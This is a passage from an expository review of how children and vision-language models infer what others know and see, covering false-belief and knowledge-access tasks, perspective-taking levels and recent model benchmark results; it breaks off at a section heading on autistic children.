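# Inferring what others know from what they perceive, in children and language models

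## Theory of mind, false belief and knowledge access

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as desires, knowledge and beliefs to others and use them to predict what others will do. People do this all day without noticing. Wellman's *Theory of Mind* (2024) gives the example of seeing a woman search through her purse. An onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Developmental psychologists have studied when children acquire this ability for more than forty years, and AI researchers now test language models with the same kinds of stories used to test children.

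Most research on theory of mind concerns belief, especially false belief. A smaller body of work concerns an inference that looks simpler: a person who looked in a box knows what is in it, and a person who did not look does not. Perceptual access means being placed to perceive a fact or event, for example by having looked in the box, been in the room or heard the remark. Knowledge attribution means judging that someone knows, or does not know, something. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues measured the imbalance between the two literatures in *Knowledge before Belief*. Their Google Scholar search in January 2018 found 7,930 works on theory of mind that mentioned a belief task, test or condition, and 897 that mentioned a knowledge or ignorance task or test.

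The focus on false belief goes back to a debate about chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for a system of inferences about mental states. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because inferring them helps to predict behaviour. The states they listed included intention, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, and then offered her pairs of photographs in which one photograph showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They took this to mean that she inferred that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

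Daniel Dennett and other philosophers replied that correctly predicting behavior is weak evidence of a theory of mind. An animal that knows there is food in a basket may expect a hungry companion to look there simply because the food is there, without considering what the companion believes. Relying on the food's actual location and relying on the companion's belief lead to different predictions only when the companion is wrong about where the food is. The false-belief task therefore tests what someone is expected to think or do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts.

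The meaning of "theory of mind" has drifted since 1978. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, found that a panel of specialists used the term for both the ability to attribute mental states and the everyday psychological principles a person draws on in doing so. They recommend "mentalizing" for the ability and "theory of mind" for the principles, and 80% of the panel accepted this narrower definition of theory of mind. Wellman's entry, from the same year, still defines theory of mind as an ability, and most experimenters use the term in that sense.

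### The Sally-Anne story, step by step

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted it for children with autism, and their simpler version became the standard one. In it, Sally leaves some chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her chocolate. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while younger children tend to say the box.

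An adult sees the answer at once, but there are several steps on the way to it.

| Step | Sally | Anne |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The chocolate went into the basket, then into the box | The same |
| What she perceived | The chocolate going into the basket, but not the move | The move to the box |
| What she knows | Not where the chocolate is now | That it is in the box |
| What she believes | That it is in the basket | That it is in the box |
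| What she will do if she wants it | Look in the basket | Look in the box |

Each row requires something that the row above does not supply. To infer knowledge from perception, the child has to understand that people know what they have seen and usually do not know what they had no way of finding out. Sally's ignorance does not settle what she does think, so to infer her belief the child must also consider what Sally saw earlier and assume that she still believes it. To infer her action from that belief, the child must also take into account that she wants the chocolate.

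The experimenter's question tests only the last row, so a wrong answer does not show where the reasoning failed. A child who reasons well about Sally's beliefs will still answer "the box" if they think she saw the move, or if they take the question to be where she *should* look. Experimenters usually add control questions about where the object was at the start and where it is now. These show whether a child has lost track of the events, but not whether the child is mistaken about what Sally saw.

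### The knowledge-access task

Knowledge-access tasks examine the step from perception to knowledge more directly by removing most of the other steps. A child who has seen what is in a container judges whether someone who has not looked knows what is there. The usual version comes from a set of theory-of-mind tasks that Wellman and David Liu published in 2004. Wang, Wang and Chui (2017), in *Young Children's Understanding of Teaching and Learning and Their Theory of Mind*, describe how they ran it with children in Hong Kong and the United States.

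The experimenter shows the child a small, plain container with a single drawer and no clue to its contents, and asks what might be inside. The experimenter then opens the drawer to reveal a toy dog and checks that the child can say what is in there. Next, the experimenter introduces a figurine, Polly, and tells the child that Polly has never seen inside the drawer. The experimenter asks whether Polly knows what is in the drawer (the target question) and whether Polly has seen inside it (the control question). The child passes only by answering "no" to both.

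The Polly task requires much less of the child than the Sally-Anne story. The child only has to infer that Polly does not know something from the fact that she has not seen it. Nothing moves, so there is no sequence of events to follow, and the experimenter tells the child outright what Polly has not seen. The child is not asked what Polly believes or what she will do.

The same set includes a false-belief task that is nearly identical in form, with a Band-Aid box in place of the plain drawer and a toy pig inside. Someone who has never opened the drawer simply doesn't know what it holds and has no particular reason to expect a dog or anything else, but someone who has never opened the box will falsely believe it holds Band-Aids because of the familiar packaging.

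The right answer to both questions is "no", so a child can pass without considering what Polly has seen, either by habitually saying "no" or by assuming that other people never know what is in drawers. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter needs a second character who has looked in the drawer, for whom the right answer to both questions is "yes".

### Knowing, not knowing and believing

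The two tasks depend on distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur. Knowledge is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. Anne knows that the chocolate is in the box, and she could not know this if the chocolate were somewhere else. People can, however, believe something false. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a person who thinks the moon landing was real can say that Bob *believes* it was faked, but not that he *knows* it was.

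A person can fail to know something without having any belief about it. Polly does not know that there is a toy dog in the drawer, and she may never have wondered what was in it. Sally has a false belief, because she wrongly thinks the chocolate is still in her basket. Anyone with a false belief about where something is also does not know where it is, but the reverse does not hold, as Polly's case illustrates. It is therefore at least possible for a child to understand Polly's position but not Sally's.

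A true belief can fall short of knowledge. Phillips and colleagues describe John, who puts his house key in his jacket pocket and does not notice it fall straight out. He has forgotten that he has a second house key in the other pocket. His belief that he has a house key on him is true, but only by luck, and most people would hesitate to say that he knows it.

Nagel (2020) points out in *The distinctive character of knowledge* that experiments have trouble separating knowledge from true belief. Someone who knows that a toy is in the drawer and someone who merely has a true belief about it will reach for the same drawer. A child who predicts the reach correctly may have attributed knowledge, true belief, or no mental state at all. Researchers have sometimes blurred the distinction too. Nagel quotes a chimpanzee study that describes its "true belief" condition as cases where the observed agent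 "knows" that an object has moved. The knowledge-access task avoids the difficulty by putting the word "know" in the question, but its results then depend on what a small child takes that word to mean.

Two further points from Phillips and colleagues limit what a child's answer about Polly can establish. First, people can attribute knowledge they do not have themselves. For example, someone can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where that is. In the drawer task the child always knows more than Polly, so the task does not test this ability. Second, perception is not the only source of knowledge. Somebody might have told Polly about the dog, or she might have worked it out. It is therefore usually reasonable to infer that Polly does not know because she has not looked, but the inference can be wrong.

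### Three senses of "precursor"

Knowledge attribution is often called a precursor of theory of mind or of false-belief understanding. "Precursor" can mean that knowledge attribution develops before the other ability, is a component of it, or helps cause it. Evidence for one of these claims is usually not evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to establish is that one ability develops earlier than the other. This requires testing the same children on both abilities, preferably over months or years, with tasks that make similar demands on memory and language. If the demands differ, the ability with the easier test will seem to develop first. Even an order found this way may hold only in some places. According to Wellman, children in Western countries tend to grasp that two people can hold different beliefs about the same situation before they pass the knowledge-access task, while in China,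 Japan and Singapore the order is reversed.

If knowledge attribution is a component of another ability, using that ability includes attributing knowledge. Anyone who has the other ability should then also be able to attribute knowledge, and disrupting knowledge attribution should disrupt the other ability. The reversal in East Asia counts against either knowledge access or diverse beliefs being a component of the other, provided the tasks measure what they are supposed to.

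Attributing knowledge is part of theory of mind by definition, because knowledge is one of the mental states on Premack and Woodruff's list. Wang and colleagues counted the knowledge-access task towards their theory-of-mind score for that reason. Whether attributing knowledge is also part of reasoning about false belief is an open question. Solving the Sally-Anne story requires registering that Sally did not see the marble being moved, but a child might go straight from what Sally saw to what she believes, without judging what she knows. Phillips and colleagues allow for this possibility. They argue that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief, but that attributing belief need not depend on it.

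The most convincing evidence that learning to judge who knows what helps children understand false belief would come from an experiment that trained some children in these judgments, gave others unrelated training, and later compared the two groups on false belief. Natural differences between children provide weaker evidence. Wellman reports that deaf children of hearing parents often don't reach until adolescence the milestones that hearing children reach before school, and he attributes the delay to missing out on talk about people's thoughts and feelings. The delay is shrinking as more deaf children receive cochlear implants early, which fits this explanation. However, this is evidence about the effect of conversation rather than knowledge attribution.

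Causal inference from scores alone is weaker still. Wang and colleagues fitted competing statistical models to the results of about two hundred children and concluded that understanding teaching and learning contributes to theory of mind. Comparing models can favour one direction of influence over another, but only under the models' assumptions, and an unmeasured factor could influence both abilities.

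### What passing a false-belief task shows

Psychologists long treated the false-belief task as the definitive test of whether a child had developed a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) argued against this practice in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*.

Their first reason is that passing the task takes more than theory of mind. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand exactly what the question means. Beliefs are normally true, so even a child who can do all this has to set aside a rule of thumb that usually works, such as expecting people to do whatever will get them what they want. Redesigning the task can't remove this difficulty.

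Bloom and German point to tasks that three-year-olds fail even though nobody in them has a false belief. In one, the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. In another, the experimenter puts a marble into a box, then hides the box and a nearby basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble into a replica box and moves it to a replica basket. Three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked where the marble *behind* the screen is. They may therefore fail the Sally task because they have trouble setting aside what is in plain view, not because they don't understand belief. Older autistic children pass the photograph and screen tasks but still fail false-belief tasks, so it is much safer to infer that they have a specific difficulty with belief.

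The second reason is that there is more to theory of mind than false belief. Two-year-olds join in pretence, attribute goals and use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. Bloom and German's best example is a 1996 study of perceptual access by Daniela O'Neill, in which two-year-olds watched a toy being put on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later wanted help getting it down, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards its place if the parent had been absent. They seem to be sensitive to what the parent knows, at an age when children cannot do the Sally-Anne task. But their behaviour could also have a simpler explanation, such as a tendency to tell people about whatever happened while they were away.

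Both reasons lead to the conclusion that passing the false-belief task is not necessary for having a theory of mind. On whether passing is sufficient, Bloom and German are more favourable to the task than their title suggests. They say that success, unlike failure, is informative, and that it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. But they also say that the task covers only one aspect of understanding other minds, so passing it does not show a full understanding. Results from the Wellman and Liu tasks support this, since children usually pass the false-belief task before they understand that a person can feel one emotion and show another.

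Passing may also be weaker evidence that a child understands belief than Bloom and German allowed. A child who guesses between two containers will be right half the time. A child might even answer correctly every time by using a rule that doesn't involve belief, such as "people who have not seen something get it wrong." Researchers can check for this by giving the same child a true-belief task, the matching control in which the person's belief fits the facts.

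## Judging what another person can see

In the drawer task, the experimenter tells the child that Polly has never seen inside the drawer. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out what someone can see from where that person is, which way they are facing and what is blocking their view.

Psychologists call this ability visual perspective-taking and divide it into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see an object. If a cereal box stands between Anna and a cup, she cannot see the cup, even though a child sitting beside the box can. Level 2 is judging how an object looks to someone. A "6" chalked on the floor looks like a "9" to a person standing on the opposite side.

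Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* that the same division applies to where things are. Whether an object is in front of or behind a person is a level 1 question, because following the person's line of sight is enough to answer it. Whether the object is on the person's left or right is a level 2 question if the person faces a different way from the observer.

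Judging whether Polly knows what is in the drawer mainly requires level 1. Level 2 matters when someone has looked but may have got the wrong impression, like the person who takes the "6" for a "9".

### Which level children reach first

Developmental psychologist John Flavell, who introduced the two levels, and his colleagues tested the distinction in three studies of three-year-olds published in 1981. In the best-known task, a picture of a turtle lies flat on a table between the child and the experimenter, so that the turtle appears to be on its feet from one side and on its back from the other. Three-year-olds could generally say whether the experimenter saw the turtle, but they often failed to realise that it looked upside down to her. Across the three studies, they did well on level 1 questions and poorly on level 2 questions.

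The age at which children pass level 2 depends heavily on the task. Moll and Meltzoff (2011) reported that 36-month-olds could tell how an object looked to an adult who viewed it through a coloured filter. In Jean Piaget's harder three-mountain task, a child picks the photograph that shows a model landscape as someone elsewhere in the room sees it. Four-year-olds typically pick the photograph of their own view, and children answer reliably only at seven or eight, according to *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

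The mountain task requires a lot of mental rotation, which the filter task doesn't require at all. The difficulty of level 2 may therefore come more from rotating the scene mentally than from understanding that things can look different to other people. Even adults, who answer level 2 questions accurately, take longer the further the other person's viewpoint is rotated from their own.

### Showing and hiding at home

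Children act on what others can see long before they can answer questions about it. In *The development in very young children of tacit knowledge concerning visual perception*, Lempers, Flavell and Flavell (1977) tested 60 children aged 1, 1½, 2, 2½ and 3 at home with their mothers' help. In some tasks, the child had to make another person see something, for example by pointing or by showing a picture. In others, the child had to hide something. In a third group of tasks, the child had to find out what someone was looking at from their pointing finger or their eyes.

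Most one-year-olds pointed and understood pointing, and sometimes held out a toy, but did little else. At a year and a half, children usually showed a picture by holding it flat, so that both people could see it. From age two, they usually turned it to face the other person, so they could no longer see it themselves. Very few children of any age held the picture so that only they could see it, as a child with no idea of other viewpoints might. Hiding came later than showing but was well established by three, when children did almost all the tasks easily.

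In one task, two-year-olds managed to show people a picture that experimenters had glued to the inside bottom of a hollow cube. The children had presumably never had to show anyone such an object, so their success counts against the explanation that they turn pictures towards people out of habit, without thinking about what those people see. Children of two to two and a half also took a person's hands away from her eyes before trying to show her something.

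Slightly older children use a speaker's line of sight when they learn words. In *Preschoolers' Perspective Taking in Word Learning*, an experimenter returned to find two unfamiliar objects, both visible to the child but only one visible to her. She looked at the one she could see and said either "There's the…" or "Where's the…", followed by a made-up word. Children aged two to four chose the object she was looking at more often after "there's" than after "where's", which makes sense because people rarely ask where something is while looking at it. Only the older children chose the right object more often than chance with both wordings.

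### Telling where someone is looking

Lempers and colleagues also reported that children of two to two and a half could usually tell where someone was looking from the eyes alone. Later experiments found that this ability appears closer to age three. In *The rapid development of explicit gaze judgment ability at 3 years*, Doherty, Anderson and Howieson tested 54 children, 18 each at ages two, three and four. The experimenter sat two metres away, kept her head still, moved her eyes about 25 degrees towards one of four objects, and asked which one she was looking at. The children also did versions of the task with photographs and drawings.

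Most three- and four-year-olds passed, but only a minority of two-year-olds did. Nearly all the children could say what a man in a picture was *pointing* at, so the younger ones had understood the question. In another task, children saw two faces with a ball between them and had to say which face was looking at the ball. They could not pass this task just by following a gaze and naming what was there, but they did about as well on it as on the others.

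A second study measured precision in 76 children aged three to six and 15 adults. Six toy animals stood on a rail halfway between the experimenter and the participant, spaced so that her gaze shifted 10 or 15 degrees from one animal to the next. On some trials she turned her head as well as her eyes.

| Age | Correct, all conditions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 77% |
| Adults | 92% |

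When only the eyes moved, three-year-olds did no better than guessing. With a head turn, they did better than chance at the wider spacing but not at the narrower one. Even adults were right only about 86% of the time when judging from the eyes alone.

Doherty and colleagues conclude that gaze judgment is a new skill at three and does not develop from infants' gaze following. They reason that if three-year-olds were drawing on an ability they had had since infancy, they should be accurate soon after they start answering at all, yet their accuracy was still improving three years later. One weakness of this argument is that nobody has established how precisely infants follow gaze, since most studies record only whether the infant looks to the correct side. Also, in the first study's video recordings, children's first glance landed on the right object about as often as they named it, so the recordings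 do not show children following a gaze they could not report.

A three-year-old may misjudge what someone saw if that person's eyes are the only clue. Experimenters studying later steps in the inference therefore have good reason to state what a character saw, or to make it obvious with a closed door or a turned back.

### Why three-year-olds deny seeing a person whose eyes are covered

Young children playing hide and seek sometimes cover their eyes and leave the rest of themselves in full view. Flavell, Shipstead and Croft found in 1980 that children between two and four also say they cannot see another person whose eyes are covered. The children's own view is unobstructed in this case, so they cannot be projecting their own inability to see onto the other person, which is the obvious explanation for how they hide.

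In *Preschoolers' mutualistic conception of seeing is related to their knowledge*, Moll, Arellano and colleagues (2015) studied what children mean by this denial. They showed 16 three-year-olds three dolls and three objects, including a toy truck. The experimenter covered a doll's eyes, or a prominent part of an object such as the truck's headlights, with her hand. She then asked whether the child could see the doll or object and whether the child could look at it.

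| Question | Doll with eyes covered | Object partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you look at…?" | 94% yes | 83% yes |
| "Can you see…?" | 58% yes | 94% yes |

The denials were largely confined to the word "see" and to people. Moll and colleagues suggest that young children treat seeing a person as something two people do together, so that "I see you" requires "you see me". This fits earlier findings that children also deny seeing someone whose eyes are open but who is looking past them, and someone in mirrored glasses, even when they know the wearer can see out.

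In a second experiment, 16 children of about three and a half answered the same questions about dolls and about the experimenter, who covered her own eyes. They said they could see the doll 40% of the time and the experimenter 33% of the time. They also took a picture test of how well they understood the phrase "each other". The children who understood it best were the most likely to deny seeing the other person (a correlation of −0.64), even after allowing for age and vocabulary. If the denials reflected general immaturity, one would expect these children to be the least likely to make them.

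The samples are small, and some answers are hard to interpret. In the second experiment, children agreed only about 60% of the time that they could *look at* someone right in front of them. They may have assumed that such an obvious question must mean something else, such as whether they could see the person's eyes.

The findings show that a child can answer "no" to a question about seeing because of how they understand the word, rather than because they misjudged the line of sight. This problem probably doesn't affect the drawer task, since it asks about seeing into a drawer, and three-year-olds used "see" much as adults do when the thing seen was an object.

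### How vision-language models do on the two levels

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so researchers can give them versions of the same tasks, and the first results were poor. In 2024, Gao and colleagues adapted the three-mountain task, using groups of cans for the mountains and a doll for the other observer. None of the 37 models scored above chance, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The same year, Leonard, Woodard and Murray reported in *Failures in perspective-taking of multimodal AI systems* that OpenAI's GPT-4o almost always failed when a figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's. They tested only that model, with only eight trials per condition.

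Prunty and colleagues ran a much larger version of that second test on four OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Each picture shows a room from above, with a person and a letter or number on the floor. At level 1, the task is to determine whether the person can see the symbol. At level 2, it is to determine what the symbol looks like to the person, or whether it is on the person's left or right. The models had trouble identifying which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow to show it.

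With that help, the better models did reasonably well at level 1. For example, o4-mini was right on 98–99% of trials when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and on a little over 80% when the person faced sideways. Level 2 was much harder. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at naming the symbol fell from 82% when the viewpoints nearly matched to 7% when they were opposed, as expected if the model answered from the camera's viewpoint.

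The models trained to reason before answering showed a different pattern. On the same question, o4-mini scored 45% when the viewpoints were close, about 30% when the person was side-on, and 57% when the person was opposite. Prunty and colleagues think the model used a mirroring trick, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9, which works for someone directly opposite but fails at the angles in between. People's accuracy does not dip at these middle angles.

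The second test checks whether a model takes another viewpoint into account without being asked to. A "director" stands behind a set of shelves and asks for, say, the smallest star. Some compartments have closed backs, so the director cannot see the objects inside and cannot be referring to them. The strongest model, o3, chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object fitted the description, but only 37% when one did. Psychologists originally used this task to show that adults make such errors too.

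In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 103 openly available models, many of them small, on pictures of a card printed with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey on the other side of it. Asked what the monkey would see, the models gave the intended answer 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and gave the camera's view instead 76% of the time. A subset of 24 models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey's view was different, but got only 26% right when asked just to rotate the characters.

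The contrast between those last two figures is useful, but the 9% is hard to interpret because the card stands upright with its back to the monkey. The monkey would see a blank surface or, if the print showed through, a mirror image. The intended answers, such as "p" for "d", are what it would see if the card lay flat on the floor between it and the camera.

The most recent results, from November 2026, are considerably better. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) placed two agents in simulated homes, gave each model one agent's view, and asked it to judge what the other agent could see. The correct answers were computed from the scene's geometry. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The level column below applies Flavell's distinction to these tasks.

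| Question about the other agent | Level | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object can it see? | 1 | 82% | 75% | 53% | 59% |
| Which object is hidden from it, or visible to it? | 1 | 71% | 65% | 48% | 45% |
| Which object did it never see in a series of images? | 1 | 63% | 57% | 43% | 41% |
| Which picture shows its view? | 2 | 65% | 53% | 42% | 36% |
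| Which picture has its left and right the correct way round? | 2 | 84% | 77% | 56% | 34% |
| At which moment did it have this view? | 2 | 81% | 77% | 60% | 42% |

All four models did better than chance on every task, though Qwen did so only narrowly on some. The models did not show the order found in children. The three stronger models did slightly better on average on the level 2 tasks than on the level 1 tasks, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this to mean much.

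People still do better, though the comparison is rough. The researchers themselves served as the human participants. On 70 questions sampled from the whole benchmark, which also covers knowledge and coordination, they averaged 94%, Gemini 71% and GPT-6 Astra 61%.

Most of GPT-6 Astra's errors on these six tasks seem to come from misreading the pictures. Yin and colleagues gave it a written record of where every object was, where each agent stood and which way it faced. The record did not state what anyone could see, so the model still had to infer that. On 20 questions per task, its average score rose from 67% to 93%. The record also contained details missing from the pictures, and it made judging visibility more like a geometry problem. Even so, a model that could not reason about another viewpoint would have gained little from it.

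When Prunty and colleagues also presented the shelves as a grid of text characters, the older models in the shelf task scored higher overall but still had trouble with the hidden objects. This does not contradict the previous result, because the models are of different generations and the shelf task also requires a model to consider the director's view unprompted.

### Line of sight or a good guess

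A model can often answer a question about what someone can see without working out their line of sight. People usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at, and someone on a sofa can usually see the television. To show whether a model depends on these patterns, a test has to include cases where they don't hold.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested whether models can tell which object a person is looking at. They took 1,360 photographs of a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects. In some series, the person kept his head still and moved only his eyes, so nothing else in the scene changed. When the person looked around naturally, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the correct object 64% of the time with two objects and 31% with four, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. People scored 94% and 76%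 on a similar set of photographs.

When head and eyes pointed to different objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object the head pointed to more often than the one the person was looking at. The direction of the eyes had no detectable effect on its answers. Three-year-olds in Doherty and colleagues' study also did better when the head turned, but they could tell roughly where the eyes were pointing. The models were instructed to answer without writing out their reasoning, and newer models may do better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few pictures in which head and eyes disagree. In support of this, further training on their photographs raised a specialised gaze-detection model's score on the mismatched cases from 16% to 34%.

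The clearest evidence on objects that block the view comes from *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether image-processing networks could judge what is visible from another point in a scene. Most networks were near chance at first, but training on the task brought them close to human accuracy. On a second version of the task, designed to defeat visual shortcuts, the trained networks fell back to chance and people did not. The networks had apparently learned cues that went along with visibility in the first set of pictures.

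Prunty and colleagues' rooms are too artificial for knowledge of typical scenes to help much, and the person can face in any direction. But nothing in the rooms blocks the view, so the level 1 question tests only whether the symbol is in front of the person. *VB* (2026) lets a model decline to answer when an image doesn't show clearly whether something is visible. The model must then give a reason, such as an obstruction or the direction of someone's gaze. This discourages guessing, although a model could still pick a plausible reason without working out the line of sight.

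SpatialToM tests current models with real obstructions and varies the positions of objects and agents. It does not test models without the picture, so its scores do not show how many questions they could answer correctly just from knowing what ordinary rooms are like. To find out, researchers could show current models pairs of images of the same room in which only a screen has moved or only the person has turned, and count a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly for both images.

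## When children infer knowledge from seeing, and where the inference fails

A child who realises that Polly never saw inside the drawer must still infer that she does not know what is in it. Psychologists often say that children can make this inference from around age three. The claim rests largely on experiments from 1989 and 1990 that contradicted one from 1988, and later studies have not resolved the disagreement. Much of it comes from how the experimenters worded their questions and scored the answers.

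### The dispute over age

Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner (1988) tested each child alongside another child. On each trial, one of the two looked into a closed box and the other did not. The experimenter asked the child being tested whether they knew or did not know what was in the box, and asked the same question about the other child. To pass for either person, the child had to answer correctly both when that person had looked and when that person had not. A child who guessed would pass one time in four, and a child who always gave the same answer would never pass.

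The children judged their own knowledge much more accurately than the other child's. In the youngest group, with a mean age of three years seven months, half passed for themselves but only 13% passed for the other child. Guessing would have produced a higher pass rate than 13%, so many children may have given the same answer whether or not the other child had looked. Wimmer and colleagues concluded that many three- and four-year-olds ignore whether another person has looked.

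Pillow (1989) asked children a simpler question, whether the person knew what was in the box. Three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds, and judged other people's knowledge about as accurately as their own.

Pratt and Bryant (1990) ran three experiments and attributed children's earlier failures to the double question. When they asked the double question, most children interrupted before the experimenter reached the second half. With the simple question, 75% of a group averaging three years eight months passed when asked about the other person's knowledge. They also asked children which of two people knew what was in a box, one who had looked inside or one who had only lifted it. Because both people interacted with the box, a child could not succeed just by choosing whoever had done so.

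In an Arizona State University thesis, *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, Gonzales (2015) compiled the pass rates from these papers and from Ruffman and Olson (1989), who also used the simple question.

| Study | Mean age (years; months) | Passed for self | Passed for other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimmer and colleagues, study 1 | 3;7 | 50% | 13% |
| | 4;6 | 94% | 56% |
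| Wimmer and colleagues, study 2 | 4;7 | 86% | 64% |
| Wimmer and colleagues, study 3 | 4;2 | 90% | 65% |
| Ruffman and Olson, study 1 | 3;6 | 87% | 39% |
| Ruffman and Olson, study 2 | 3;7 | 82% | 41% |
| Pillow, study 1 | 3;5 | 69% | 56% |
| | 4;6 | 69% | 75% |
| Pratt and Bryant, study 2 | 3;8 | 81% | 75% |

The double question cannot fully explain the low scores. Gonzales points out that Ruffman and Olson found the same gap between self and other without using it. Wimmer and colleagues also used the double question when asking children about themselves, and nearly all the four-and-a-half-year-olds could handle it.

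Gonzales traces part of the disagreement to scoring. Pillow's "self" and "other" columns do not measure quite the same thing as those of the other studies. In Pillow's study, a child passed for "self" by judging both people correctly on a trial where the child had looked, and for "other" by doing so on a trial where the other person had looked. Suppose a child always knows whether they themselves know something, but only guesses about others. Under Wimmer and colleagues' scoring, this child would always pass for self and would pass for other a quarter of the time. Under Pillow's scoring, the child would pass half the time for each, so the gap between self and other would disappear. Pillow's three-year-olds passed only somewhat more than half the time.

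Pratt and Bryant scored their answers as Wimmer and colleagues had, so scoring does not explain their high figure. Gonzales suspects the warm-up, in which the experimenter handed out coloured tokens, asked the child "Do you have the green tokens?" and then asked the same about the other person. In all four papers, whenever one person knew what was in the box, the other did not. A child could therefore answer correctly about the other person by reversing their answer about themselves, and may have learned to do so in the warm-up. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

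The ages of Pratt and Bryant's children are also in some doubt. Schmidt and Pyers (2011), in *Children's Understanding of the Link Between Sensory Perception and Knowledge*, give the mean age of the younger group as 4.2 years, about half a year above the figure in the table. The two figures may come from different experiments. Friedman, Griffin and colleagues (2003), in *Problems with the Seeing = Knowing Rule*, cite the choice between two people as something four-year-olds can do, but don't claim that three-year-olds can.

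### Separating the child's knowledge from the other person's

Gonzales ran two studies in which children could not answer by reversing their own state of knowledge. In one task, the experimenter opened one of two boxes to show the child a key, left the other box closed, and asked whether the child knew what was in each. In a separate task, a doll looked into one of two boxes while the child saw into neither. Just before each question about the doll, the experimenter repeated whether it had looked in that box, so the child didn't have to remember what the doll had seen or work it out from a line of sight.

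In the first study, with 66 children, 53% of three-year-olds passed for themselves and 34% passed for the doll. Among four-year-olds the figures were 79% and 58%, and among five-year-olds both were 93%. Gonzales estimated that children have a 50% chance of passing for themselves at 39 months and for the doll at 46 months. In the second study, 43 children practised answering yes and no before the test. Among three-year-olds, 56% passed for themselves and 44% for the doll. Among the older children, the figures were 83% and 70%.

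Gonzales takes the gap as evidence of introspection, with children noticing that they know something before they understand how anyone comes to know it. The second study supports this less firmly than the first, because the gap was smaller and Gonzales tested it only after pooling the data from both studies. A simpler explanation for the gap is that children who have seen the key can try to recall what is in the box, but cannot do this for the doll because they have no idea what it saw. Some children did answer "a key", which Gonzales counted as a "yes".

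The results for the doll suggest that many three-year-olds do not reliably infer "she knows" from "she looked", even right after an adult tells them who looked. In the first study, a quarter of the three-year-olds said the doll knew what was in both boxes, 16% said it knew neither, and 13% got the two boxes the wrong way round. No single mistaken rule explains all these errors. Gonzales also cites a 1988 study by Perner and Ogden in which most four-year-olds could explain why someone who had looked in a box knew what was in it. Most three-year-olds could not, although most could explain why someone was hungry.

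Even children who pass may not mean quite what adults mean by "know", since most of those in another of Gonzales's tasks seem to have treated a lucky guess as knowledge. A doll picked one of two boxes to find a pencil, without having seen inside either. When the doll was right, most children said it had known where the pencil was, and when it was wrong, most said it had not known. Of the 36 children who had correctly judged what the doll knew from looking, 30 answered this way.

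### When two possibilities remain

Schmidt and Pyers obtained even lower scores from three-year-olds. They tested 33 three-year-olds, averaging about three and a half, and 31 four-year-olds, using two adults instead of dolls. The child saw two toy animals, such as a pig and a horse, and the experimenter secretly put one of them in a box. One adult looked inside while the other wore a blindfold. The experimenter then reminded the child that the box held either a pig or a horse, and asked whether each adult knew which it was.

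Only three of the three-year-olds judged both adults correctly on all three trials, compared with 19 of the four-year-olds. Each adult then held up a picture of a different animal, and the child had to say who was right. As in Pratt and Bryant's task, the child chose between two people, but only five three-year-olds were right every time, about as many as one would expect from guessing.

On other trials, one adult listened to the animal's sound through headphones while the other covered her ears. The results were almost the same. Schmidt and Pyers conclude that children come to understand seeing and hearing as sources of knowledge at the same time. If children learned the connection mainly from their own experience of each sense, we would expect them to understand seeing first, because they rely so much on sight. However, the seeing and hearing trials had the same format, so anything confusing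 about it would have lowered both scores.

Most of the three-year-olds who failed said that both adults knew. Schmidt and Pyers suggest that young children may overestimate what adults know. The reminder that the box held a pig or a horse may also have misled the three-year-olds. In *Escape from Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) tested how well 92 children aged three to seven could judge whether they themselves knew what was in a box. Even three-year-olds judged correctly that they knew when they had seen the object go in, and that they did not know when they had no idea what it could be. But when they had seen two objects and knew only that one of them was inside, children did not reliably recognise their ignorance until after age five. A three-year-old who thinks that "a pig or a horse" is enough to know what is in the box may well think that the blindfolded adult knows too.

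### Autistic children and the choice between looking and lifting

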